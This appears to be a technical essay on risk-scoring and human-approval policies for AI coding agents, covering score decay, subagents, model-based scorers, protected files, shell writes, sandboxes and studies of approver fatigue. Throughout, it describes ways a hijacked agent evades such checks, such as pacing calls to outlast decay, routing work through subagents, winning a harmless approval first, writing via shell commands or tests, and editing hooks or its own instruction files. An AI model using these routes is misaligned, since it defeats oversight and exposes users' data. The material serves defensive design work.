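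In the Databricks demonstration, two documents bring the score to 60, and the policy stops the agent from emailing a report. If that score halved every 20 calls and routine calls added nothing, it would fall below the threshold of 50 after six calls, and the agent could then send the report. An attacker who knew about the decay could use the injection to tell the agent to list the files in six folders first.

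Each risk entry in PRISM has a limited lifetime, and the software regularly deletes expired entries. Li acknowledges that protection against a gradual attack depends on this lifetime and on how the attacker paces the attack. Measuring decay or expiry by the clock also lets the score fall while the agent is idle. If the programmer goes to lunch, the entries may expire, and the agent then resumes work with a clean score and the same hostile page in its context. Counting calls instead of time avoids this.

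*DreamGuard* (2026) keeps two records of suspicion that fade at different speeds. One is a moving average in which older readings gradually lose weight, so weak but persistent evidence still registers. The other averages only the most recent readings, so it responds better to a sudden spike. If the moving average gives each new reading a weight of 0.1 and the recent window holds four readings, a reading of 1 after a run of zeros raises the moving average to 0.10 and the window's average to 0.25. Four quiet readings later, the window's average is back at zero, but the moving average is still about 0.07. This is a sensible way to track suspicion, but the effect of reading a confidential file would eventually fade from both records.

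A policy can also stop risk from fading after certain events. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, multiplies the risk from a user's earlier requests by 0.7 at each turn. An isolated weak signal of 0.30 drops to 0.21 after one quiet turn, which is low enough for the system to ignore. But once the system detects any of three kinds of drift in a session, it changes the multiplier to 1, so the risk no longer fades.

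The same idea suggests keeping two totals for an agent's session:

score = exposure points + (suspicion and activity points, with decay)

The two documents in the Databricks example would then keep the score at 60, and the policy would still block an email a hundred calls later. The drawback is that an agent whose task requires reading many confidential files will stay above the threshold for the rest of the session. The safe way to lower the score is to start a new session whose context doesn't include those files. A summary of the old conversation isn't necessarily safe to include, because it may contain the confidential facts or the injected instruction.

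People can also correct mistakes in the score. If someone examines a flagged page and finds that it only quotes an attack, the software can remove the points that alarm added. Approving one email doesn't justify the same reduction, because it doesn't show that everything the agent has read is harmless.

### Subagents and later sessions

A score also needs a defined scope, and PRISM shows why one scope may not be enough. It tracks risk from incoming and outgoing messages under a conversation's identifier, and risk from prompts and tool use under a session's identifier, so that unrelated sessions don't share risk just because their messages pass through the same channel. A suspicious message can still affect both scores, because PRISM scans it on arrival for the conversation's risk and then scans the prompt built from it for the session's. High conversation risk can block outgoing messages,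 and high session risk can block dangerous tools. All of this depends on the gateway passing along the right session identifier.

Agents can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. If the subagent starts with a score of zero, the first agent can escape its restrictions by giving the subagent a confidential text to email. As session risk rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and at a high level stops the agent from creating subagents.

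A less drastic approach is to pass exposure points between agents along with the content. A subagent would start with the exposure points of the agent that wrote its instructions, because those instructions may contain anything that agent has read. When the subagent reports back, the first agent would take on any points the subagent had gained. Suppose the first agent has 40 exposure points and the subagent reads a web page worth 20. After reading the subagent's summary, the first agent should have 60. Without this rule, an agent could read hostile pages through subagents while keeping a low score.

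Activity limits should cover an agent and all its subagents together. Otherwise, an agent limited to 20 emails could create ten subagents and send 200 more through them. It is harder to decide which agents' scores an alarm should raise. An alarm about instructions that the first agent wrote for a subagent should count against both. If a subagent finds a hostile page but returns only a number that ordinary code has checked, there is much less reason to restrict the first agent.

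PRISM clears a session's risk when the session ends, but an operator can set it to save the risk state across gateway restarts. This distinction makes sense as long as the content disappears with the session. If the agent saves notes for its next session, the exposure should carry over with them, because otherwise an injection could remain in the notes after the score returns to zero.

File labels can carry a record of exposure to confidential data from one session to the next without giving the user a permanent score. Zaharia and colleagues explain that once an agent has opened a confidential document, Omnigent's Google Drive policy lets it write only to documents in the confidential set. Anything the agent copies therefore stays in a file with the right label, and a later session that opens the file can have the right number of points added to its risk score.

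Totals that last beyond a session make most sense for quantities that add up, such as spending. Zaharia and colleagues suggest a daily spending cap for each user on top of the cap for each session, so that users can't avoid the limit by opening many conversations. Carrying suspicion over in the same way would often penalise the wrong party. If an agent finds an injection on a website, that is a reason to distrust the website in future, not the user who started the session.

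### Scores set by a language model

Labels, counters and fixed patterns miss anything their designers did not anticipate. A pattern written to catch "ignore your previous instructions" won't match a polite request to treat a new document as the only valid guidance. A language model can detect that the two mean the same thing, which is the main argument for using one to help set the score.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) includes a scorer of this kind. It sends a language model the tool's name, a shortened version of the arguments and some extracted features. The model returns a risk level, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injections, the full system missed about 4% of risky cases, while a rival called Progent missed 47%. Both wrongly flagged about 37% of harmless cases. These results don't isolate the language model's contribution.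 A running score needs caution with such detectors because false alarms add up. If a scorer flagged 37% of harmless calls and each flag added 10 points, an ordinary session would reach 50 after about 14 calls.

The main objection is that an attacker may be able to manipulate the scorer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request it is judging, because that content could cause it to rate the request as low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed logic make the final decision based on the type of action, its target, and changing signals such as frequency and recent anomalies. A language model may contribute, but the fixed logic has to check its answer.

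Showing the scoring model only the proposed call, not the web page behind it, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A hijacked agent writes the call's arguments, so it can include text meant for the scoring model. Shortening the arguments creates another weakness, because it may cut off the harmful part of a long command.

This objection applies to the proposal by Fleming and colleagues because their model both calculates the task's risk and estimates its own uncertainty. A request that tricks the model into giving low values for both gets automatic approval. They recognise the danger but leave defences to future work, suggesting separate models for planning the task and assessing its risk. Ordinary code could remove part of the problem. The tools' risk scores are already in a table, so once the model has listed the tools the task needs, code can look up their scores and take the maximum.

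A safer arrangement is to let the model add points but never subtract them, and to cap what it can add:

score = points from fixed rules + model's points (from 0 to 20)

Suppose the fixed rules give 40 points and the threshold is 50. If the model detects a disguised injection and adds 15, the next watched call needs approval. If the model misses the injection and adds nothing, the score stays at 40, the same as without the model. The score could be lower, though, if the designers had weakened the fixed rules because they expected the model to catch more.

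Similarly, ClawSentry's first model reviewer can raise the risk assigned by the fixed rules, but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance that applies only to the current call. It can't remove certain serious findings. The overhead is manageable because most calls never reach a model. In tests with five reviewer models, the fixed rules handled 8,310 events, and the gateway made 1,150 requests for model review, about 14% as many.

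PRISM also treats its language model as a secondary source. For selected tools, it first checks results against patterns and sends only suspicious text to a scanner that can call the model. If the scanner fails, PRISM adds a limited amount to the risk score, so an attacker can't get a lower score by crashing it. But if the patterns alone give a very high score, the scanner skips the model, so PRISM can't use it to recognize that an alarming passage is a quotation in a training article.

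Restricting a model to adding points has the same drawback, in that the model can't correct the fixed rules' false alarms. An attacker can also still use text that makes the model rate ordinary actions as dangerous. This can push harmless sessions over the threshold, creating extra approval requests for the people in charge.

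## How does a file write move from allowed to needing approval?

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that misreads some customers' dates of birth. The project is under version control, and the agent's policy has these settings:

```
points:     fetch a web page            30
            read a confidential file    25
            any other read or write      0
decay:      none
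threshold:  calls that write a file need approval at 50 or more
```

As in the earlier pseudocode, the software checks the score before each call and adds the points afterwards. These numbers are invented, including the threshold of 50, which a real team would have to choose from test data. The agent fixes a mistake in the date code, looks up date formats on the web and writes a test. It then opens the customer file to see which formats it contains, and goes back to the date code to add one that it missed.

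| Step | Proposed call | Score before | Decision | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `src/dates.py` | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| 2 | Write `src/dates.py` | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| 3 | Fetch a web page | 0 | Allow | 30 |
| 4 | Write `tests/test_dates.py` | 30 | Allow | 30 |
| 5 | Read `data/customers.csv` (confidential) | 30 | Allow | 55 |
| 6 | Write `src/dates.py` | 55 | Ask | 55 |

Steps 2 and 6 use the same tool on the same path, and only the score has changed.

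The order of the two risky reads doesn't matter, since 25 + 30 is also 55. Two web pages would give 60, and two confidential files exactly 50. With two confidential files and no web page, the agent has read nothing from an unknown site, so an approval request mainly guards against the agent copying customer data into the code by mistake.

Step 4 is a weak point in this policy. If the web page contained an injection, the agent may already have been following it when it wrote the test, and the policy allowed that write at a score of 30. The agent hadn't read the customer file yet, so the test couldn't contain any customer data, but a hostile test can open the file itself when someone runs it. The score wouldn't change, because the agent never read the file with its own tool. A threshold of 30 would have required approval for this write, but also for every write after a single web search.

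### What the approval request has to show

At step 6, the software holds the write and sends the programmer a request like this one:

```
Write to src/dates.py needs your approval

Score: 55 (writes need approval from 50)
  +30  step 3: fetched "Date formats explained", unknown site
  +25  step 5: read data/customers.csv, confidential

Change:
      FORMATS = [
          "%Y-%m-%d",
  +       "%d/%m/%Y",    # e.g. Marta Lindqvist, 14/03/1981
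      ]

Approving allows this write only.
```

The new line fixes the bug, but its comment contains a real customer's name and date of birth. Someone who saw only the change could easily mistake them for a made-up example. The programmer can see from the list of events that the agent has just read the customer file, and can check the comment against it. The path shows that everyone with access to the project's code would be able to read the data.

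Sigdel and Baral give a sample record of a decision to hold an overwrite of a configuration file. It contains a risk score of 0.71, the reason for the hold (overwriting this type of file requires approval) and a hint about how to proceed. A person can check the reason against the file's name, but the score is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what produced it.

The guard from pkg.go.dev that keeps a taint flag is part of an agent program called tomo. According to tomo's *policy* (2026), an approver receives the tool's name, class and input, and the reason for asking. For a file write, the input may contain the complete new text without the old, so the approver can't spot one changed line in 400. The software should therefore compare the new text with the file on disk and show the approver a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The agent's own description can't replace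 the diff, because a hijacked agent can describe a harmful change as a bug fix.

The request also has to make clear what a "yes" covers. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the tool's approval prompt includes an option to allow later actions only when it can show everything that option would permit. A user who refuses can add a reason, which Claude Code passes to the agent so that it can continue. Here the programmer could refuse and write "take the customer out of the comment". The agent's corrected version would also need approval, because the score is still 55.

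If the software logs these requests, the log will also contain the customer's details. tomo replaces anything that looks like a password or key before it writes to its log, but it would leave in a name or date of birth. The log therefore needs the same protection as the customer file. A complete request only helps if someone reads it, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

### If the file changes before the programmer answers

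The programmer may take an hour to respond, and in that time a colleague's agent might add a function to `src/dates.py`. If the waiting write replaces the whole file, approving it would delete the new function, even though the diff showed no deletion. If the write inserts a line at a fixed position, the line might end up in the middle of the new function.

To catch changes made to a file while a write awaits approval, the software can store a hash of the existing file with the request. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. The software computes the hash again just before writing. If the hash differs, the software cancels the write, produces a new diff and asks again. It also has to lock the file while it compares and writes, or another process could change the file between the two steps. Security engineers call this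 kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use.

The proposed text must also stay the same. In Sigdel and Baral's sample tool call, the new contents appear only as a short reference to text stored elsewhere. This works as long as nothing can change the stored text after the programmer has seen it.

The file's location can also change while a write request waits for approval. A symbolic link is a file or folder name that leads to another place on the disk. If a process replaced the `src` folder with a link during the wait, the approved text would go somewhere else. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that the permission check approved. This check covers only the file's location, so it doesn't replace the comparison of contents.

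The score may also rise while the request waits for approval, for example because a subagent fetches another page. The request is still valid, since the agent wrote the text before the subagent fetched that page. But the programmer approved the write knowing about only two risky events, so the approval shouldn't cover a third.

### What happens to the score after approval

Suppose the agent removes the comment and the programmer approves the corrected line. The agent then wants to improve the test, revise the date code, fetch a second web page and revise the date code again. What happens next depends on how the policy responds to the approval. It could leave the score and the threshold unchanged, reset the score to zero, or raise the threshold by half, from 50 to 75.

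| Next call | Keep the score | Reset the score | Raise the threshold to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write `tests/test_dates.py` | Ask (55) | Allow (0) | Allow (55) |
| Write `src/dates.py` | Ask (55) | Allow (0) | Allow (55) |
| Fetch a second web page | Score rises to 85 | Score rises to 30 | Score rises to 85 |
| Write `src/dates.py` | Ask (85) | Allow (30) | Ask (85) |

Keeping the score is the most accurate choice, because the customer file and the first web page are still in the agent's context. It's also the most tiresome, because if the task needs 20 more writes, the programmer gets 20 more approval requests, unless the work moves to a new session without the risky content.

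Resetting the score after an approval discards the record of the agent's exposure. The agent could put the customer's name back into the comment in its next write without triggering an approval request. An attacker can exploit this by telling the agent to propose something harmless first, so that the approval resets the score before the agent attempts the harmful action. A reset can also erase events that the programmer never saw, such as a subagent fetching a page while the approval was pending.

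Raising the threshold after an approval treats that approval as covering what the agent has read so far. Writes then run without interruption until something new raises the score. A second web page would bring it to 85 and a second confidential file would bring it to 80, so either would trigger another approval request. An attacker can still get a harmless write approved first, and the second write will then run at 55 without approval.

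The gaps between approval requests also widen if every approval raises the threshold by half. After an approval at 85, the threshold is 112.5, and one more web page reaches it. After the next approval, the threshold is 168.75, which takes two more pages to reach. A policy can avoid this by requiring a new approval whenever the exposure has grown since the last one, whatever the total.

Sinha and Zaharia describe how Omnigent's risk-score policy requests approval, as do Zaharia and colleagues, but neither group explains what an approval does to the score. Claude Code lets the user approve file edits until the session ends. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, however, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, rejects any stored approval of a potentially dangerous action. In the team's example, a user approves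 an agent's legitimate change to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens. If the software remembers the approval, an attacker can later use the agent to plant code in the same file.

Keeping the score is the safer default. Raising the threshold is reasonable for edits that are easy to undo, if the request offers it as a separate choice, such as "allow writes in this folder until the agent reads something new". A loosely defined approval can cover far more than the programmer meant. In an example from ai-tool-guard, the software remembers approvals by the tool's name alone, so after a user approves one email, the agent can send more to anyone. If file writes worked the same way, approving one edit to `src/dates.py` would let the agent edit every other file the tool can reach.

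The same problem arises if the programmer approves all edits for the session at step 2, when the score is zero. At that point, the programmer can't account for the customer file that the agent reads at step 5. The software should therefore check the score before it looks for stored approvals, so that step 6 still needs a new approval.

### Four kinds of file write

So far the policy has treated all file writes alike, although their consequences vary a great deal. Some writes destroy the only copy of something, while others destroy nothing but put code where another program will run it. A better policy separates at least these classes:

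| Kind of write | What it can destroy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New file in the project | Nothing | By score |
| Edit to a file whose current version is saved in version control | Nothing permanently | By score |
| Overwrite of a file with no saved copy | The old contents | Save a copy first, or ask at any score |
| File that other programs run automatically or that instructs an agent | Possibly nothing, but it can do harm later | Ask or deny at any score |

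Creating a new file is the easiest write to undo, and some policies limit agents to files they created in the same session. A new file can still hold stolen data or hostile code, so the risk score applies to it.

Version control can restore only versions that someone has committed. In the example session, nobody committed the agent's first fix after step 2. If step 6 damages `src/dates.py`, the programmer can restore the version from before the session but not the first fix. Step 6 therefore meets the table's definition of an overwrite with no saved copy.

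Software can check for this. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status`, which lists changes that aren't yet in version control, and passes the result to the classifier. A policy for file writes could use the same command. A simpler option is to copy every file before the agent changes it and keep the copies where the agent can't write. All overwrites are then reversible, so the risk score can determine whether they need approval.

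Deleting a file, or moving another file on top of it, belongs in the same category as overwriting it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* requires approval for every call Codex makes to an outside tool whose own description marks it as destructive. This rule applies at any risk score, but it relies on the tool's maker having labelled the tool correctly.

With these classes, the check before a write becomes:

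```
on proposed_write(path):
    target = the real location, after following links
    if target is protected:               ask or deny
    if target is outside the project:     ask
    if target exists with no saved copy:  save one, or ask
    if score >= 50:                       ask
    otherwise:                            allow
```

The check for protected files comes first because a new file can be dangerous too. For example, pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, automatically loads any `conftest.py` file in the test folder. If the agent creates one, its code runs the next time anyone runs the tests there.

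### Files that need a fixed rule at any score

Git, a version control program, can run a script called a hook whenever a programmer saves a version. If an agent writes a hostile hook, the script runs later with the programmer's permissions, possibly days after the session ends. An attacker can use shell start-up files, editor settings and build settings in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that this works even if the agent has no tool for running commands, because some other program runs the file.

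Instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, may contain no code, but agents read them at the start of a session and treat them as guidance from the user. NVIDIA's testers got agents to edit their own instruction and memory files, then used the changes to make later requests look like debugging by an authorised user.

A session score protects such files poorly, for two reasons. First, an agent with a low score may still have read something hostile. The example policy gives ordinary project files zero points, but NVIDIA lists malicious code repositories and proposed code changes among the places where attackers hide injections. An agent could pick up an injection at step 1 and still have a score of zero at step 2. Second, a poisoned instruction file, like the saved notes discussed earlier, outlasts the session and its score.

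General guidance on agent security supports the same approach. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of any confidence score. They are discussing confidence in a single action, but the same argument applies to a session's risk score.

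Claude Code has a fixed list of protected paths, including the folders for git, several code editors and Claude Code's own settings, along with shell start-up files and the settings of some build tools. In the mode where users review edits themselves and the mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically, a write to any of these paths needs approval, even if an "allow" rule in the settings covers it. In automatic mode, the classifier decides. A mode that skips permission checks allows these writes, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

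The list also omits files that matter in a coding project, including `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `Makefile` and `package.json`. The last two can contain commands that run when someone builds or tests the project. Someone who has chosen to accept edits automatically won't get a request when the agent changes one of these files. A team can require approval for them by adding its own "ask" rules, which apply even in the mode that skips other checks. A rule such as `Edit(Makefile)` covers every built-in tool that edits files. Claude Code also accepts `Write(Makefile)` but never matches an edit against it.

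NVIDIA's guidance is stricter. It calls for software that blocks an agent from changing configuration files for agents and their extensions, even with the user's approval, so a person has to edit them by hand. This seems right for hooks, shell start-up files and agent settings, because agents seldom need to change them and a single careless approval can give an attacker lasting access. Asking for approval every time is more practical for build files, because ordinary tasks, such as adding a library, often involve them.

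There is no sharp line between these files and the rest of a project, since `src/dates.py` is also code that someone will run. NVIDIA's advice to let agents write only where nothing is executable suits an office assistant, but it would keep a coding agent from doing its job. A workable test is whether a program will run or act on the file without anyone choosing to run that code. A git hook meets that test, but an ordinary source file usually doesn't.

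The software must also apply the rule to the file that a write will actually change. If `notes.txt` is a symbolic link to a git hook, checking only the name won't reveal that. Li's PRISM normalizes a path before comparing it with the protected paths, but Li says the check compares the path's text and doesn't account for symbolic links. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule applies if it matches either the name or the real location, while an "allow" rule has to match both. Its editing tools also won't write to a path that is itself a link.

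### Writes through the shell

Most coding agents can also run shell commands, and dozens of commands can change a file. If the policy watches only the file-writing tool, the agent can get around the approval request at step 6 with a command like this:

```
echo "new code" > src/dates.py
```

An agent that can't use one tool may try another, even if it hasn't been hijacked. The policy therefore has to classify a call by what it does to files, whichever tool the agent uses.

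Claude Code does part of this. It examines each part of a combined command separately. When a command sends its output to a file, as in the example, or uses `tee` to copy its input into files, Claude Code checks the destination against the rules for edits. If it can't determine what a command does, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as read-only.

However, the text of a command doesn't always show which files it will change. Suppose that at step 4 the agent wrote a test that also rewrites `src/dates.py`. After step 5, when the score is 55, the agent runs `pytest`. The command doesn't mention `src/dates.py`, but running it changes the file. Anthropic acknowledges that its file rules don't cover a script that opens files itself. PRISM rejects some commands that contain code, such as `python -c` followed by a program, but this doesn't help if the code is already in a file.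 Reviewers who approve commands one at a time are likely to allow `pytest` too, because it's a normal part of the job. NVIDIA warns that when an attacker can influence the agent, allowing such routine commands amounts to permission to run anything.

A sandbox closes this gap because the operating system enforces it. Every program opens files through the operating system, so the sandbox can block a forbidden write even if it comes from a script that another script started. But software that checks tool calls can't monitor what a command does once it is running.

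According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox in Codex determines where the agent can write, which paths stay protected and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when the agent has to ask, for example before acting outside the sandbox. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project folder writable except for `.devcontainer`, which holds development environment settings and stays read-only. The profile also blocks all access to `.env` files, which often contain passwords. A profile like this enforces the fixed rules for protected files on shell commands too.

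The profile can't enforce the score on its own, because it permits writes to `src/dates.py` at both step 2 and step 6. `pytest` could therefore still change the file at a score of 55. tomo handles this by treating commands like writes. Once the session has taken in outside content, both need approval unless the user has set an explicit rule for that tool. In the example session, every command that isn't known to be read-only would need approval once the score reached 50.

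A less disruptive method is to change the sandbox when the score reaches the threshold. New commands would run with the project folder read-only and a temporary folder for their output, so the agent could still run its tests. It would have to change the project through the file-writing tool, where the programmer sees a diff. Sandboxes usually fix a program's permissions when it starts, so any program the agent had left running in the background could still write to the project, and the software would have to stop it.

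The sandbox also reduces the danger from the test that the agent wrote at step 4, when the risk score was only 30. If sandboxed commands can't open `data/customers.csv` or reach the network, a malicious test run there can't read the customers' details or send them anywhere. That protection ends when the programmer runs the same test in an ordinary terminal.

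## What can a human approver catch, and how many requests are too many?

In the example session, the policy held a write containing a real customer's name for the programmer's approval. An escalation like this prevents harm only if the person reads the harmful call and refuses it.

### How products ask for approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Runtime approval, in which the software pauses the agent until a person decides, appears in 15 of the products but only 5 of the papers and 4 of the plugins.

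Products differ in what triggers a request. Some request approval before every action, while Codex does so when a command would reach outside its sandbox. Others request it when a call matches a list of dangerous patterns or a rule the user wrote, when the action's estimated risk is high, or when the agent has little confidence in its choice. None of the triggers in the survey is a running total over a session.

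One approval can cover a single command, a whole plan, or every action of one type until the session ends. An "always allow" option makes the approval permanent, and some products have a mode that approves everything. Broad approvals reduce the number of requests, but Wang, Li and Tian found that permissions usually only widen during a session, because few products help users narrow them again.

If stored approvals override the risk score, many users may never see the approval requests it triggers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

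### What an approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve out of habit, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching harmful requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99%. A careful reviewer who refuses those 10 and another 20 that look doubtful approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through nine or ten of the harmful requests.

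A careless reviewer would refuse harmful requests only slightly more often than harmless ones. If a reviewer refuses both equally often, the review adds only delay. Measuring the difference requires test requests already known to be harmful or harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no, but people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design. Neither figure shows how many of the approved requests users should have refused.

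Approval habits also change with experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something seems unusual. That can work for edits that version control can undo, but not for emails, because they are sent before anyone can interrupt.

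In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is encouraging for a policy that escalates file writes. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

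### Tests with known harmful requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Users may do better on their own machines than these figures suggest, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic published the figures to support a product that replaces human review. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was chosen at random. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 requests, part of the decline within a session reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain the low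 refusal rates in any case, because the rate was only 17% near the start of a session.

Better information helps human approvers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the harm is visible only in the file's history, as with the customer's name in the code comment.

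Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of request:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

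Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half from the top row to the bottom, while approvals of harmless ones fell by about six points, so the reviewers were mostly telling the two apart better rather than simply refusing more. It is uncertain whether linking the events helps more than listing them. After adjustment, linking was 7.9 points better, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either layout.

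Even an attentive reader can't spot the problem in some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and lists human review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, one request showed only `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains.

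Sending people fewer and more informative requests may not make them review better. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, and a larger share of them were excessive, but it approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

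The groups aren't strictly comparable, because participants in the second group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. People who objected strongly may have chosen "never", in which case their objections weren't counted. Many of the actions were also mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have wanted them. But the second group blocked less overreach in total, even including what its "never" rules stopped. Reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

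### When more requests stop less harm

The share of harmful writes that a policy stops is a product:

share stopped = share escalated × share of those that the reviewer refuses

A stricter policy can stop fewer harmful writes if its extra requests overload the reviewer. For example, a policy that escalates 70% of harmful writes to a reviewer who refuses 80% of those requests stops 56% of harmful writes (0.70 × 0.80). If a stricter policy escalates 95% but the overloaded reviewer refuses only 40% of the requests, it stops 38% (0.95 × 0.40).

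Harmless requests cause the overload. Suppose there are 20 harmful writes and 1,000 harmless ones, and that the first policy escalates 5% of the harmless writes and the second 30%. The reviewer gets 64 requests under the first policy (14 harmful and 50 harmless) and 319 under the second (19 harmful and 300 harmless). In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median review took roughly 33 seconds when the request linked the relevant events. At that rate, the reviewer would need about 35 minutes under the first policy and almost three hours under the second.

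The stricter policy does better only if its reviewer refuses more than 0.56 / 0.95, or about 59%, of the harmful requests. It still does better if inattention lowers the reviewer's refusal rate from 80% to 60%, but not if the rate falls to 40%. No study has found how many requests per day would push a reviewer below 59%, and the number surely varies with the person and with how demanding each request is.

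The same calculation gives worse results with the refusal rates Anthropic measured. If reviewers refuse 17% of the harmful writes they see, a policy that escalates 70% of harmful writes stops about 12% of them. If reviewers refuse 5%, a policy that escalates 95% stops about 5%. Even a policy that escalated every harmful write would stop only 17% if its reviewers refused as often as Anthropic's testers did when they were freshest. The refusal rate therefore matters as much as the detection rate when a team sets the threshold. A team can measure its own refusal rate by planting requests, as Anthropic did, provided that approving one runs nothing.

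A sandbox can reduce the number of requests without loosening the policy, because routine commands can run inside it without approval. Wang, Li and Tian cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%.

### Other responses to a crossed threshold

Asking a person is only one thing that the software can do when the score reaches the threshold.

| Response | If the agent is hijacked | If it was a false alarm |
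|---|---|---|
| Deny the call | Stops this call | The agent has to do without it |
| Delay the call | Helps only if someone is watching | Costs time |
| Narrow the tools | Limits every later call too | Restricts the rest of the session |
| Warn the model | The agent may ignore the warning | Costs almost nothing |
| Have the agent reconsider | The agent may confirm the attacker's choice | Costs one more model call |

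Denying an action is less disruptive if the agent can carry on working. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic argues that mistaken blocks therefore do little harm, because the agent usually needs only one retry. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

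Denials based on a session's score are harder to recover from. At a score of 55, every other way of writing the file needs approval too, so retrying doesn't help. The agent can still be useful if the policy allows a harmless alternative, such as saving its proposed change as a patch in a temporary folder for the programmer to apply later.

A delay suits actions that someone might want to cancel, such as sending an email, which the system could hold for ten minutes. If neither a person nor another check reviews the email in that time, delaying it has the same effect as allowing it.

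Restricting the agent's tools, for example by cutting off the network once the agent has read the customer file, works regardless of what the agent believes, while a warning works only if the agent heeds it. Claude Code adds a warning when a detector finds a likely injection in a tool's result, and Anthropic treats this warning as an extra layer in front of the classifier.

Du and colleagues' RATION makes the agent reconsider. Some evidence that this helps comes from agents that operate phones by tapping the screen. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested an instruction to ask, before granting an app any permission, whether the current task required it. With this instruction, models that had been granting permissions freely granted far fewer unnecessary ones. Gemini and Qwen still granted most of the permissions that their tasks needed, while GPT and Doubao also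 began to refuse legitimate ones. The result applies to agents that are merely too obliging. An agent following an injected instruction may consider the attacker's task its own and truthfully answer that the task requires the permission.

The software can also send the request to another model instead of a person. Wang, Li and Tian found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as evidence that people can't be replaced. Their finding was soon out of date. In late April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that would cross the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). That August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

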